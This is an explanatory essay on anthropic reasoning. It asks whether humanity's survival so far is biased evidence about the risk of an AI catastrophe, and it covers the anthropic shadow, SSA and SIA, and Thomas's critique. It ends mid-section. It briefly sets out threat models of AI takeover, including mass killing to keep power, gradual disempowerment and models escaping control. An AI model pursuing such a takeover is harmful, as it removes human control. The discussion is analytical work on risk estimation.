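# Whether survival so far is biased evidence about AI catastrophe when humans or AIs would remain to observe it

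## The question and the ideas it needs

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because someone must exist to gather evidence. Writers on catastrophic risk have applied the idea to asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). The dispute begins with the inference that the risk of an AI system killing everyone or seizing control of the world is probably low, because none has done so in about seventy years of AI research.

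Some people reply that nobody could have observed the alternative. If an AI system had wiped out humanity in 2020, no human would now be looking back. Everyone who does look back finds a clean record, whether the danger was slight or enormous, so they argue that a clean record is weak evidence about how large the danger was. Researchers call the past catastrophes that people could not find in their own record, because those catastrophes would have prevented their existence, the anthropic shadow.

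The reply fits disasters that leave nobody behind. An AI catastrophe might instead leave most people alive but powerless, or it might kill every human and leave machines that can examine the past. Whether survival so far is biased evidence then depends on who would remain, whether they count as observers, and which rule of reasoning one applies to them.

### Survivorship and observation selection

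In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) describes a man named David who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. David finds ten people who follow the diet and have reached the age of 100, and he learns that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he looked for centenarians and would presumably have found some even if the diet were quite unhealthy. But if David had picked his ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had then lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. The two cases differ in how David chose the people, even if the ten medical histories are identical.

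In David's case the filter is his own search. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, uses the term "observation selection effect" only for a filter that no change of method can remove, namely the requirement that somebody be there to have the data. His first example is the origin of intelligent life. Any intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its home planet, however rare intelligence is, so the fact that it evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily on planets like Earth. More data of the same kind would not help, because if humans could ask every alien in the cosmos by telepathy whether intelligence had evolved on the alien's home planet, every answer would be yes.

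Bostrom notes that the hypotheses that intelligence is common and that it is rare predict our observation equally well only if both imply that intelligence would have evolved somewhere. If a hypothesis implies that intelligence probably evolved nowhere, it predicts that there would probably be no observers, so our existence counts against it. Much of the later argument about AI depends on whether a world that suffered a catastrophe resembles one barren planet among many inhabited ones or a universe with nobody in it.

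An observer selection effect can also be partial. In *Observer selection effects*, Anders Sandberg defines it as a correlation between some property of a thing and the existence of observers, and a correlation can be weak or strong. His model of nuclear war first assumes that war leaves no observers, then that it leaves far fewer. The qualitative result hardly changes, because most observers who look back still see a history in which war was avoided.

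### How evidence changes a belief

The likelihood of evidence on a hypothesis is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Evidence shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made it more likely, in proportion to their likelihoods. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's book, a man faces two urns that look the same. One holds ten balls and the other a million, each set numbered from 1 upwards. He chooses an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws ball number 7. The probability of that draw is 1 in 10 from the ten-ball urn and 1 in 1,000,000 from the million-ball urn, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. Since he began at even odds, he should now be 99.999% confident that he chose the ten-ball urn.

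If both urns had made the draw equally likely, he would have learned nothing about which one he had. The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose someone thinks it equally probable that the past decade carried a 1% chance or a 50% chance of an AI system killing everyone. The decade passed without this happening. On a plain reading, the likelihood of that outcome is 0.99 on the 1% hypothesis and 0.50 on the 50% hypothesis, so belief in the 50% hypothesis drops from 50% to about 34%. Someone who holds that only survivors can ask the question will say that the likelihood of *finding* that it didn't happen is 1 on both hypotheses, and will stay at 50%. The two people agree about the facts and about Bayes' theorem (the formula for this kind of updating), but disagree about which likelihoods to put into it.

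### Rules for counting observers

In this literature, an observer is a being whose existence counts in such calculations. Whether an observer must be conscious is disputed. Two rules dominate the discussion, and Bostrom gave both their usual names.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if he or she were a random member of all the actual observers in some group, called the reference class. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of the same book, illustrates this with a dungeon of one hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. The prisoners know that ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, but they cannot see their own cell's colour. Under SSA, each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If they all bet on blue, ninety will win, compared with about fifty if they bet by flipping coins. Any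 other shared level of confidence would also let an outsider offer bets on which the prisoners were certain to lose money as a group. The same reasoning applies even if the prisoners have been in their cells since birth, because SSA is a rule for reasoning under ignorance and does not assume that anyone was randomly assigned a place.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person should also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The chapter shows how the two rules differ using a thought experiment in which a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails, the machine makes one room containing a man with a black beard. On heads, it makes the same room and man, plus a second room containing a man with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, and everyone knows the set-up.

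Consider a man sitting in the dark. Using SSA alone, he gives heads a probability of 1/2, since the coin is fair. When the lights come on and he sees a black beard, he notes that this had a likelihood of 1 on tails but only 1/2 on heads, and his confidence in heads falls to 1/3. If he adds SIA, he starts elsewhere. Heads makes two observers and tails makes one, so in the dark he already gives heads 2/3. The black beard then brings him down to 1/2, the bare chance of the coin. (Writers who speak of "SSA" as a rival to SIA mean SSA used alone, and the name has that sense from here on.)

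Bostrom rejects SIA mainly because of a thought experiment he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the cosmos, the other a trillion times as many, and the physical evidence is neutral. A philosopher who accepts SIA can tell the physicists to cancel the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the more populous one is already about a trillion times more probable. Defenders of SIA also find this uncomfortable, but they think SSA has worse consequences, including the doomsday argument, in which our early place among all observers makes a very populous future less likely.

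SSA also needs a reference class, which it does not supply. Often the choice makes no difference. If polar bears occupied ten of the blue cells in the dungeon, a human prisoner would know he was not a bear and put his chance of being in a blue cell at 80 in 90, whether or not bears are observers. The choice matters when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. Suppose the coin-tossing machine always puts a man in Room 1 and, on heads only, puts something else in Room 2. The man learns that he is in Room 1. He should give heads a probability of 1/3 if the other occupant would have been a second man, but 1/2 if it would have been a rock, since he could not have been a rock.

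AI systems fall somewhere between the man and the rock. Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* lists "superintelligent computers" among the borderline cases, along with angels and posthumans, and says that perhaps no intellect is too smart to belong to the class. His earlier paper, *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking*, sets out several candidates for the class: all conscious beings, all beings able to understand the doomsday argument, or only those who have heard of it. He called the problem unsolved. An AI system with no experience could still understand the argument, so it would belong to the second of these classes but not to the class of conscious beings.

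Some authors count observer-moments, which are brief stretches of one observer's existence, instead of whole lives. Bostrom imagines a man with severe amnesia, the only observer ever to exist, who spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. At any moment he should give probability 2/3 to being in Room 1, because two thirds of his observer-moments occur there. If observer-moments are measured by experience rather than clock time, a mind running on faster hardware may have more of them per second, so a few AI systems could count as much as a large human population.

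Counting moments also makes SSA more flexible. Suppose the bearded men each spend an hour in the dark and an hour in the light. If all their moments belong to one reference class, the man who has seen his black beard still assigns heads a probability of 1/3. Bostrom argues that he may instead put moments that differ this much in what the observer knows into separate classes, which returns the answer to 1/2 without SIA. Dividing classes this way removes some of SSA's strangest results, but it makes the answer depend on a choice that SSA does not specify.

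### Who would remain

An AI takeover is the seizure of control over the world by AI systems, whether or not humans survive it. Estimates of how many people would die differ widely. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives several reasons to expect deaths: killing many people might make a takeover more likely to succeed or help the AI systems keep power afterwards, earlier failed attempts might kill many, and the industrial expansion that followed a takeover could kill humans as a side effect. None of these reasons implies that everyone would die.

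AI systems could also gain control without seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a path on which AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, and humans gradually lose influence over all three. This path ends in disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future while many or all humans remain alive.

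Selection effects depend less on how AI systems take over than on who is left afterward. There may be nobody, for instance if AI systems help start a war that kills all humans and the machines then break down without maintenance. There may be only AI systems. A few humans may survive in hiding or captivity, or nearly everyone may survive but hold no power.

"We could not have observed it" can mean that nobody could have observed the catastrophe, that no human could have, or that the particular person now reasoning about it could not have. An outcome is censored for a reasoner if that reasoner could not have observed it had it happened. The table applies these distinctions to a person alive today and a catastrophe in the recent past.

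| Who remains | Could anyone have observed it? | Could a human? | Could I? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No, barring observers beyond Earth | No | No |
| AI systems only | Yes, if AI systems are observers | No | No |
| A few humans | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Nearly all humans, without power | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Thomas distinguishes the three claims using two characters. Jack lives on Earth, where a volcanic eruption could have ended all life before his generation. Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, which faces no such danger. Jill could have recorded a fatal eruption, but no one on Earth, including Jack, could have. Anyone who wants to correct for selection must say which of these facts justifies the correction. The fact that Jack himself could not have observed the eruption seems too common to justify it. Almost any large event before a person's birth would have changed who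 met whom, and therefore who was born, yet people still learn from history.

### Past takeovers and future ones

The selection effect applies only to a takeover that would already have happened. If one had killed everyone in 2025, no human would be alive in 2026 to report it. A takeover in 2030, however lethal it turns out to be, does not affect who is alive in 2026, so people today can observe that it has not yet happened. The past record is only indirect evidence about that future event, because it relies on the assumption that the danger then will resemble the danger so far.

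That assumption is weak for AI, because years without catastrophe are evidence of safety only if AI systems capable of causing one existed at the time. A 1997 chess program could not have taken over the world, so its failure to do so is no evidence of safety. If capable systems carried a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, the probability of avoiding one for seventy years would be about 0.06%, but for two years it would be 81%. Someone who thinks capable systems have existed for only two years should therefore take little comfort from survival so far, even if there is no observation selection effect.

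## The case that survival tells us little

The argument for a correction grew out of work on natural disasters. Researchers estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions partly from how often these events have happened. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that such estimates are systematically too low for events that would leave no observers. They used a simple model that Ćirković (2007) had already worked through in full in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*.

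### The factor of 5.5

Take a period of the past, perhaps a million years, in which one huge volcanic eruption may or may not occur. Let P be the chance that it occurs and Q the chance that humans survive it. There are then three possible histories. With probability 1 − P there is no eruption, with probability PQ there is an eruption that humans survive, and with probability P(1 − Q) there is an eruption that kills everyone. Only the first two histories contain anyone who can look back. Among those, the proportion with an eruption is

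PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of 1 in 2 is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors should expect to find. Ćirković calls this ratio the overconfidence parameter. In general it equals (1 − P + PQ)/Q, and it grows quickly as the event becomes deadlier. The table keeps P at 0.5.

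| Chance Q of surviving the event | Frequency in surviving histories | True chance divided by that frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 50.5 |
| 0 | 0% | Infinite |

The ratio is also larger for rarer events, and with Q at 0.1 it approaches 10 as P approaches zero. Ćirković chose his numbers with the eruption of Toba in mind. Toba erupted in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago and, according to one disputed hypothesis, left only about 1,000 humans alive.

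In the bottom row, survivors find no events, whatever the value of P. In a passage Thomas quotes, Ćirković and colleagues wrote that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". If an AI takeover would have killed every possible observer, the absence of takeovers from the record belongs in this row.

Whether the 5.5 is also the amount by which to correct an estimate is another matter. Thomas denies it, on the ground that survival is itself evidence of a low P. The correction needs some reason to set that evidence aside, and *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies two assumptions that would supply one. A person could treat their own existence as certain on every hypothesis. All that remains to explain is then what the record contains given that someone is there to read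 it, and a frequency of 1 in 11 fits a P of 1/2 best. A commenter on the essay defended this by contrasting a bird, which sees every history, with a worm that could only ever have lived in the histories without disaster. The worm, on this view, should calculate with the worm's probabilities. (The commenter later withdrew the argument.)

The other assumption is that there are very many inhabited planets and that one's reference class contains only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. With enough planets, some will reach that stage even if eruptions are frequent and deadly, so the existence of such observers is no evidence about P. This resembles the standard explanation of why Earth is so hospitable. But it is hard to say what "the same stage" means for other planets. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years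 after the first language. The answer depends on which definition is used, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

### Sterilized planets and slow evolution

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that its collisions might trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that we get "a false sense of security" from the fact that more violent collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years without destroying Earth. Even if vacuum decay sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, everyone able to consider the risk would live in a region that had escaped by chance so far.

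Tegmark and Bostrom then looked for evidence that survivors could still observe. If particles from space could turn planets into black holes, some of the planets from Mercury to Neptune should have become black holes in the past 4.6 billion years, and people on Earth could have survived to notice. Vacuum decay is harder to test for, because the destruction arrives together with the light that would have revealed it. They used the date of Earth's formation instead, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilizing events come on average once every τ years, a region escapes them for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, nearly all observers therefore live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late enough to rule out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They concluded that such catastrophes happen less than about once in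 a billion years.

That last step works only for a catastrophe that also prevents new planets from forming, as vacuum decay would. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) objected that most of the mechanisms Tegmark and Bostrom discussed do not meet the condition their argument needs. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

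Tegmark and Bostrom's list of external dangers includes annihilation by a "hostile space-colonizing robot race", but their bound does not in general cover disasters that humans make possible by developing new technology. So by their reasoning, our survival so far may tell us nothing about the risk from human-built AI, and their bound can't be used to estimate that risk instead.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how much the correction matters for our species. They assumed a constant yearly chance μ of extinction from natural causes, so the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. That record would be a million times less likely under a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 than under a negligible risk, and ten times less likely under a risk of 1 in 87,000. Counting from the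 origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, moves the tenfold threshold to 1 in 870,000.

Those figures assume that someone could have observed a short record as easily as a long one. But humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing or science, and until then nobody could have examined the record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this delay in four ways. In the most extreme, becoming an observer always takes a fixed time τ. The first τ years then carry no information about the risk, and the likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)). If τ is close to 200,000 years, even a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 is compatible with the record.

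If the step to observers instead happens by chance and could come at any time, the bounds shift by less than a factor of two, no matter how slow the step is on average. This is because when extinction is frequent, the species that survive long enough to become observers are mostly those that do so early. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years and typically need a million years to become observers. The few that succeed will mostly do so within the first thousand years or so, so they will have a short history. A long history therefore remains good evidence of safety. The other two models, in which the step becomes likelier over time or consists of several smaller steps, produce a severe bias only if early observers are almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that they are, partly because modern human behaviour appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years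 ago, more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

They do not extend their bounds to dangers that our ancestors never faced, and they name artificial general intelligence as one that future technology might bring. But their model shows that, for survival to be uninformative about AI, nobody could have existed to ask the question any earlier. Survival becomes informative again once early observers are possible, and people were around to ask questions long before anyone built a computer.

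### The argument reaches AI

This disagreement surfaced on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of the post *size of the smallest recursively self improving ai*. The post concerns how short a program could be and still start a "FOOM", a process in which an AI system improves itself repeatedly and soon outstrips everything else. Its author wondered whether a FOOM must be difficult to start, since mainstream AI research had not yet caused one. One commenter called this inference dangerous, because if a FOOM had happened "we wouldn't be here".

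Another participant asked why, in that case, we should be modern people in an unlikely universe rather than cave dwellers in a likely one. The answer was that we are still here to observe it, and that anyone with a body must be in a universe where AI has not dismantled everyone. The reply was that universes with unfriendly AI also contain people with bodies, but they live earlier. If unfriendly AI is hard to build, people who live as late as we do make up a larger share of humanity, so finding oneself this late suggests that it is hard.

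To assess the reply, suppose there are 100 civilizations. Each has nine generations before AI arrives and a late, tenth generation if it survives, all of equal size. If dangerous AI is easy to build, 90 civilizations die before the tenth generation, so 10 of the 910 generations, or 1.1%, are late. If dangerous AI is hard to build, only 10 civilizations die, so 90 of the 990 generations, or 9.1%, are late. Someone who reasons as a random member of the whole population, and then learns that they live late, should favour the second hypothesis by about eight to one. If their reference class contains only the tenth generation, they learn nothing from living late, because everyone in that class lives late on either hypothesis.

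So the sceptical commenter needs a narrow class of observers. Turchin (2022) defends one in *A Pin and a Balloon*. He answers the objection that earlier humans could have observed a shorter record by saying that "qualified" observers appeared only about fifty years ago. That excludes the cave dwellers, but it doesn't quite settle the matter for AI. Someone in 1980 would have qualified, and no AI system of 1980 could have killed everybody. Living decades later would still count as some evidence of safety unless the class were narrowed further to people who live after dangerous systems exist, and each narrowing makes the class look more designed to give the answer.

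### Whether past luck means present fragility

Turchin is mainly concerned with what a lucky past implies about the present. He imagines a sterilizing catastrophe with a half-life of 100 million years, meaning that a planet has an even chance of escaping it in each 100-million-year period. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so it would have escaped 45 times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 35 trillion. Its inhabitants could still expect many millions of years more, which is more than enough time to settle other planets, so the hidden danger would not by itself be urgent.

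Turchin worries that people might set off the overdue catastrophe themselves, much as a pin can burst an overinflated balloon that has hung undisturbed for some time. He calls this condition anthropic fragility, and he thinks it arises only if the catastrophe was likely but by luck didn't happen. The probability of the catastrophe must also depend on a quantity that builds up slowly towards a tipping point, human activity must be able to change that quantity, and people must not know where the tipping point lies. Turchin's chief example is runaway global warming, where he argues that a long run of tolerable climates may have hidden how close the tipping point is.

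One objection is that surviving by luck often leaves nothing weakened. A man who crosses a minefield without touching a mine is as healthy as before, and the next minefield is just as dangerous to him as to anyone else. Turchin accepts this for asteroids. Earth does not become easier to hit because asteroids have missed it, and humans could realistically cause an impact only by changing an asteroid's path. His conclusion therefore depends on the physical mechanism behind each danger, and the selection effect alone cannot establish it.

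Anyone arguing that risk from AI has been building up would have to name the quantity that is growing, which might be computing power or the number of AI agents with access to important systems. If catastrophe becomes likely above some level of either, and the world is already close to that level, a modest increase could be enough to reach it. If each new model instead carries its own separate risk, earlier good luck does not affect the risk from the next release. Survival so far is consistent with both possibilities. Evidence from the systems themselves could help distinguish them, for example if tests showed that recent models had come close to escaping control.

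### Futures in which something delays AI

The arguments so far concern catastrophes that might already have happened, because a future catastrophe has not yet removed any observers. Some writers still think people should expect to see signs now of whatever will save them later.

Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, starts from the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, which is SSA applied to observer-moments. He supposes that worlds that survive AI will contain vast numbers of conscious beings who remember or simulate their past, while worlds that perish will not. We are then more likely to be in a world that survives. If AI is also dangerous, imminent and hard to make safe, something else must prevent catastrophe. Karlin suggests a "Rollback", a disaster short of extinction that sets AI back by years or decades before the early 2030s. It might be a bioterrorist attack involving AI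 that makes the technology taboo worldwide, or a US-China war over Taiwan that destroys the supply of advanced chips. He adopts the premise for the sake of argument and acknowledges that philosophers dispute it.

Karlin says his argument still works if most people now alive die, provided that the world as a whole goes on to have a long and populous future. The argument requires those future memories and simulations to count as moments like ours. Otherwise, the same rule leads to the doomsday argument, which favours a short future. It also requires the worlds that AI takes over to have few observers. If the AI systems there were conscious and remembered human history, those worlds could have just as many observer-moments, and there would be no reason to expect a war to prevent the takeover.

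Turchin, commenting on Karlin's essay, thought a war that delayed AI by five years would add too few observers to matter. He thought the delay would have to be much longer and suggested around 1,000 years at roughly today's level of civilization, perhaps because drones kept destroying every large computing centre. Another commenter compared the idea to a belief that God-given souls protect civilization from extinction, with anthropic terms replacing religious ones.

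In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Miller and Turchin derive a similar expectation from quantum immortality, the idea that if every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, a person will always find themselves in a branch where they have survived. They test the idea with a puzzle. A man who does not know the tenth digit of π guesses it before going to sleep. Overnight, seven quantum coins are tossed, and he is killed unless his guess was right or all seven land heads. His guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of saving him. If he wakes up, ordinary Bayesian reasoning makes him about 93% confident in his guess. But if he is certain he will wake up, it seems he should be that confident before he goes to sleep, which is absurd because he has learned nothing about π.

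Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is in a similar position. They might survive because they are wrong about the danger, as with guessing the digit, or because something unlikely happens, as with the coins. Miller and Turchin see three options: no longer assigning probabilities in such cases, accepting the absurd-looking confidence, or expecting chance events to help one survive. They call the third a "future anthropic shadow" and give a war over Taiwan as a possible sign of it, because a chip shortage would slow AI down. They admit that they have not proved the effect exists and that it is unclear how future survival could change what is likely now.

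Their argument requires less than Karlin's does, only that one person's experience continues, however many others die. But this weakens the prediction of a delay, because that person could survive as the prisoner of an AI system. Miller and Turchin concede that their version of quantum immortality does not exclude futures full of suffering. If captivity counts as survival, the person can survive without a war over Taiwan or anything else delaying AI.

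### The AI catastrophes that fit

The backward-looking argument does not depend on the future in this way, and it is the stronger of the two. It applies most fully when Q, which now means the chance that any observer is left, is close to zero.

To come near this, an AI catastrophe would have to be fast and kill every human. Survivors, even powerless ones, would push Q back towards 1. In a slow takeover, many people would live through years in which AI systems were visibly gaining control. Seeing no such signs today is therefore evidence that no slow takeover is far advanced, even if its final stage would leave nobody alive. A war or an engineered disease that killed everyone within weeks might give no comparable warning.

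Finally, the catastrophe would have to leave no observers, either because the machines failed too or because they lacked whatever makes something an observer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues define an observer broadly, as anything that can gather and analyse data about its own survival, and say this requires neither consciousness nor biology. By their definition, machines that outlived humanity and studied their own past would be observers, so Q could be well above zero even if every human died.

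## The case that no catastrophe needs a correction

On a rival view, it makes no difference who would remain after a catastrophe. Thomas, who defends this view in most detail, argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. A record without catastrophes is therefore evidence that the risk is low, even for a catastrophe that would have left nobody to observe it.

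Thomas illustrates this with a woman named Sarah, who fishes a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns almost nothing about smaller fish from her catch. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are strong evidence that there are no small ones. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, but the size of the holes is evidence about the pond only in the second. In the case of catastrophes, being alive limits what people can observe, and Thomas thinks the fact that they are alive is also evidence about the danger, as the holes are evidence about the pond in the second version.

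### From a coin to a volcano

Thomas's main case extends the volcano model over many generations, with a chance P of an eruption before each one and a chance Q that life survives it. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large, and he knows Q but not P. The rocks show that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far, and that life survived them all. Thomas argues that Jack should become confident that P is close to f, starting with a coin example and changing one feature at a time.

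Jacob flips a coin n times to estimate P, its chance of landing heads. If he gets k heads, the probability of his exact sequence is P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k), which is highest when P equals k/n. More flips make the peak narrower, so 40% heads in 400 flips rules out far more values of P than 40% heads in 20 flips.

Jacob now has a dog, Gemma, who barks with a known chance of 1 − Q whenever she sees heads. She stays silent throughout. Her silence gives Jacob no further evidence about how likely heads is, because he has already counted the heads, and given k heads, the probability of silence is Q^k whatever the value of P.

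If eruptions replace heads and fatal eruptions replace barks, Jacob's position becomes that of Jill, who studies Earth from the safety of Mars. The probability of the history she sees is Q^k × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k), and Q^k again drops out when she compares values of P. Unlike Jacob's coin, however, the eruptions affect how many people ever live.

The last step moves from Jill to Jack, whose existence depended on Earth's luck. Thomas supposes that they share nearly all their evidence. Both know the set-up, the full record, and that Jack and Jill exist and belong to the nth generations of their planets. Jack also knows that he is Jack. This would affect his estimate of P only if being Jack rather than Jill were more likely on some values of P than on others. But whatever P is, their shared evidence leaves him the same two possibilities, that he is Jack or that he is Jill. Jack also has to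 learn from observation that no eruption was fatal. Like Jill, he infers it from the fact that Earth has an nth generation.

If every eruption is fatal, so that Q is zero, Jack will find no eruptions and should conclude that P is close to zero. He is like someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low in both cases.

### Why the two effects cancel

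Thomas accepts that survivors should expect an eruption frequency of only about 1/11 when P is 1/2 and Q is 0.1. So for someone who already knows that no eruption was fatal, finding a frequency of 1/11 is strong evidence that P is near 1/2. Thomas denies only that this person should end up believing that P is near 1/2, because the absence of fatal eruptions had already made a low P much more probable.

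Suppose that people lived through one eruption in a history of eleven generations, and that Q is 0.1.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given no fatal eruption | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

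The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues described, which favours the higher chance, but the first row favours the lower chance much more strongly. One head in eleven flips of an ordinary coin would also favour 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1, so Jack gets the same odds as if he had ignored the danger to himself.

Thomas calls reliance on the second row alone a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a test result without considering how common the condition is. Suppose everyone who is healthy tests negative for a disease, but so do 1% of people who have it. If 999 of 1,000 people are ill, about ten ill people and the one healthy person will test negative. Someone who tests negative still has about a 91% chance of being ill, even though the result is strong evidence of health. Similarly, a frequency of 1/11 can be strong evidence that P is 1/2 and still leave that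 value very improbable.

Thomas finds the same omission in two other calculations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans eventually became observers and asked what the length of our record adds. But humans had to survive until then to become observers, and that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes this evidence, the likelihood returns to e^(−μt), and a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 is again a million times less well supported than a negligible one, however long observers took to appear. Tegmark and Bostrom similarly took the existence of observers on Earth as given. If they had counted the whole 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence, their 95% lower bound on the average time between such events would have risen from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years.

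The cancellation does not depend on death. If each eruption might turn the sky permanently from blue to green, instead of threatening life, people under a blue sky would on average find fewer eruptions in their past than the true chance implies. But a blue sky is also more likely when eruptions are rare, and once people have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about that chance from the colour of the sky. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that this kind of reasoning applies to any set of things subject to uncertain selection, not just to observers.

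### When beliefs should match known chances

The step from the barking dog to Mars needs the premise that someone who knows an event has chance P should give it probability P, even if the event affects how many people will exist. This premise conflicts with a similar one about a more unusual situation, although it sounds harmless.

Suppose Jacob knows how the world works but does not know which person in it he is. He thinks it equally likely that the world contains 10 people or 100. Learning that he is Jacob has a probability of 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so it favours the small world by ten to one. If a fair coin decided the world's size, he can give the two outcomes equal probability before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both.

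David Lewis's Principal Principle says that beliefs should usually match known chances. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) applies this rule after people know who they are. In his version, it applies directly to someone whose evidence picks out one person at one time in each possible world. People who reason about chances nearly always know who they are, and he thinks it would be unfortunate if their conclusions depended on what to believe in the bizarre state of not knowing.

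The choice also blocks the doomsday argument. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that humanity ends after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance that it ends after 100 quadrillion. A woman learns that she is the 70 billionth person. By the doomsday argument, she should then multiply her odds of the early ending by a million. On Thomas's rule, she should give the early ending a probability of 1/2 once she knows her place, so before that she should have been almost certain of the later ending. Thomas accepts this, since hardly anyone is ever in that position.

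Thomas is less satisfied with what his rule implies about copies. In a large enough universe, other people may have the same evidence as us, so that nobody's evidence picks out exactly one person. He concludes that we should then favour hypotheses on which we have more copies, beyond what the chances alone suggest. This doesn't seem to support the anthropic shadow, because more copies of Jack would survive if eruptions were rare, so the adjustment would favour a low P.

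*Against Self-Location* (2024) challenges a different part of the argument, Jack's comparison with Jill, which treats the two identities as equally likely. It contends that beliefs purely about which person one is are not objective enough to carry much weight in scientific reasoning. Thomas considers a milder version of this worry, in which Jack may start with other probabilities. He replies that this freedom would not separate Jack's position from Jill's, because it would permit Jack to think the danger greater than Jill does without giving him a reason to.

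Rejecting the premise about chances would not restore the original argument for a correction. The eruptions affect the number of people in the same way whether Jack or Jill is reasoning. If that number matters, both should adjust their estimates, even though Jill could have observed a fatal eruption.

### A machine in Jill's place

Thomas does not discuss AI takeover, but his argument extends to it. Suppose an AI system would have kept running for the past decade even if another system had killed every human. Like Jill, it could have recorded the extinction, whereas a human engineer in the same building could not have. At the end of the decade, both know that humans are still alive, how long dangerous systems have existed and what those systems have done.

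If the machine and the engineer both began at even odds between a 1% and a 50% chance of extinction over the decade, then after a decade without extinction the machine should update in the ordinary way and give the 50% hypothesis a probability of about 34%. The engineer should do the same, because being the engineer rather than the machine is equally likely under both hypotheses.

The machine's only role is to show that the engineer's inability to observe extinction is irrelevant. It need not be conscious or even exist, because the engineer's evidence about the decade would be the same without it. On this view, a given observation has the same weight whether a takeover would have left nobody, only machines, a few captives or nearly everyone.

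The comparison works only for a machine that would have existed with or without a takeover. If a takeover would have created an AI system, that system's existence would be evidence that the takeover had happened, so the system would not be in Jill's position. The comparison also does not make a short record stronger, because the machine has no more years of evidence about dangerous systems than the engineer has.

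### Deciding in advance

Critics of the anthropic shadow also argue from consistency over time. They imagine a person who faces a danger and decides beforehand how her future self should form beliefs. If she would not want her future self to ignore survival as evidence, anyone who plans to ignore it has a reason to change the plan.

They test this with a game that uses a coin whose sides read 0 and 1. The player thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land 0. Before each toss, she states a probability p that it will land 1, and her friend receives $1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²), where x is the result. This formula pays most on average when she states the probability she actually believes. If the coin lands 1, she dies and the game ends, but her friend keeps the money.

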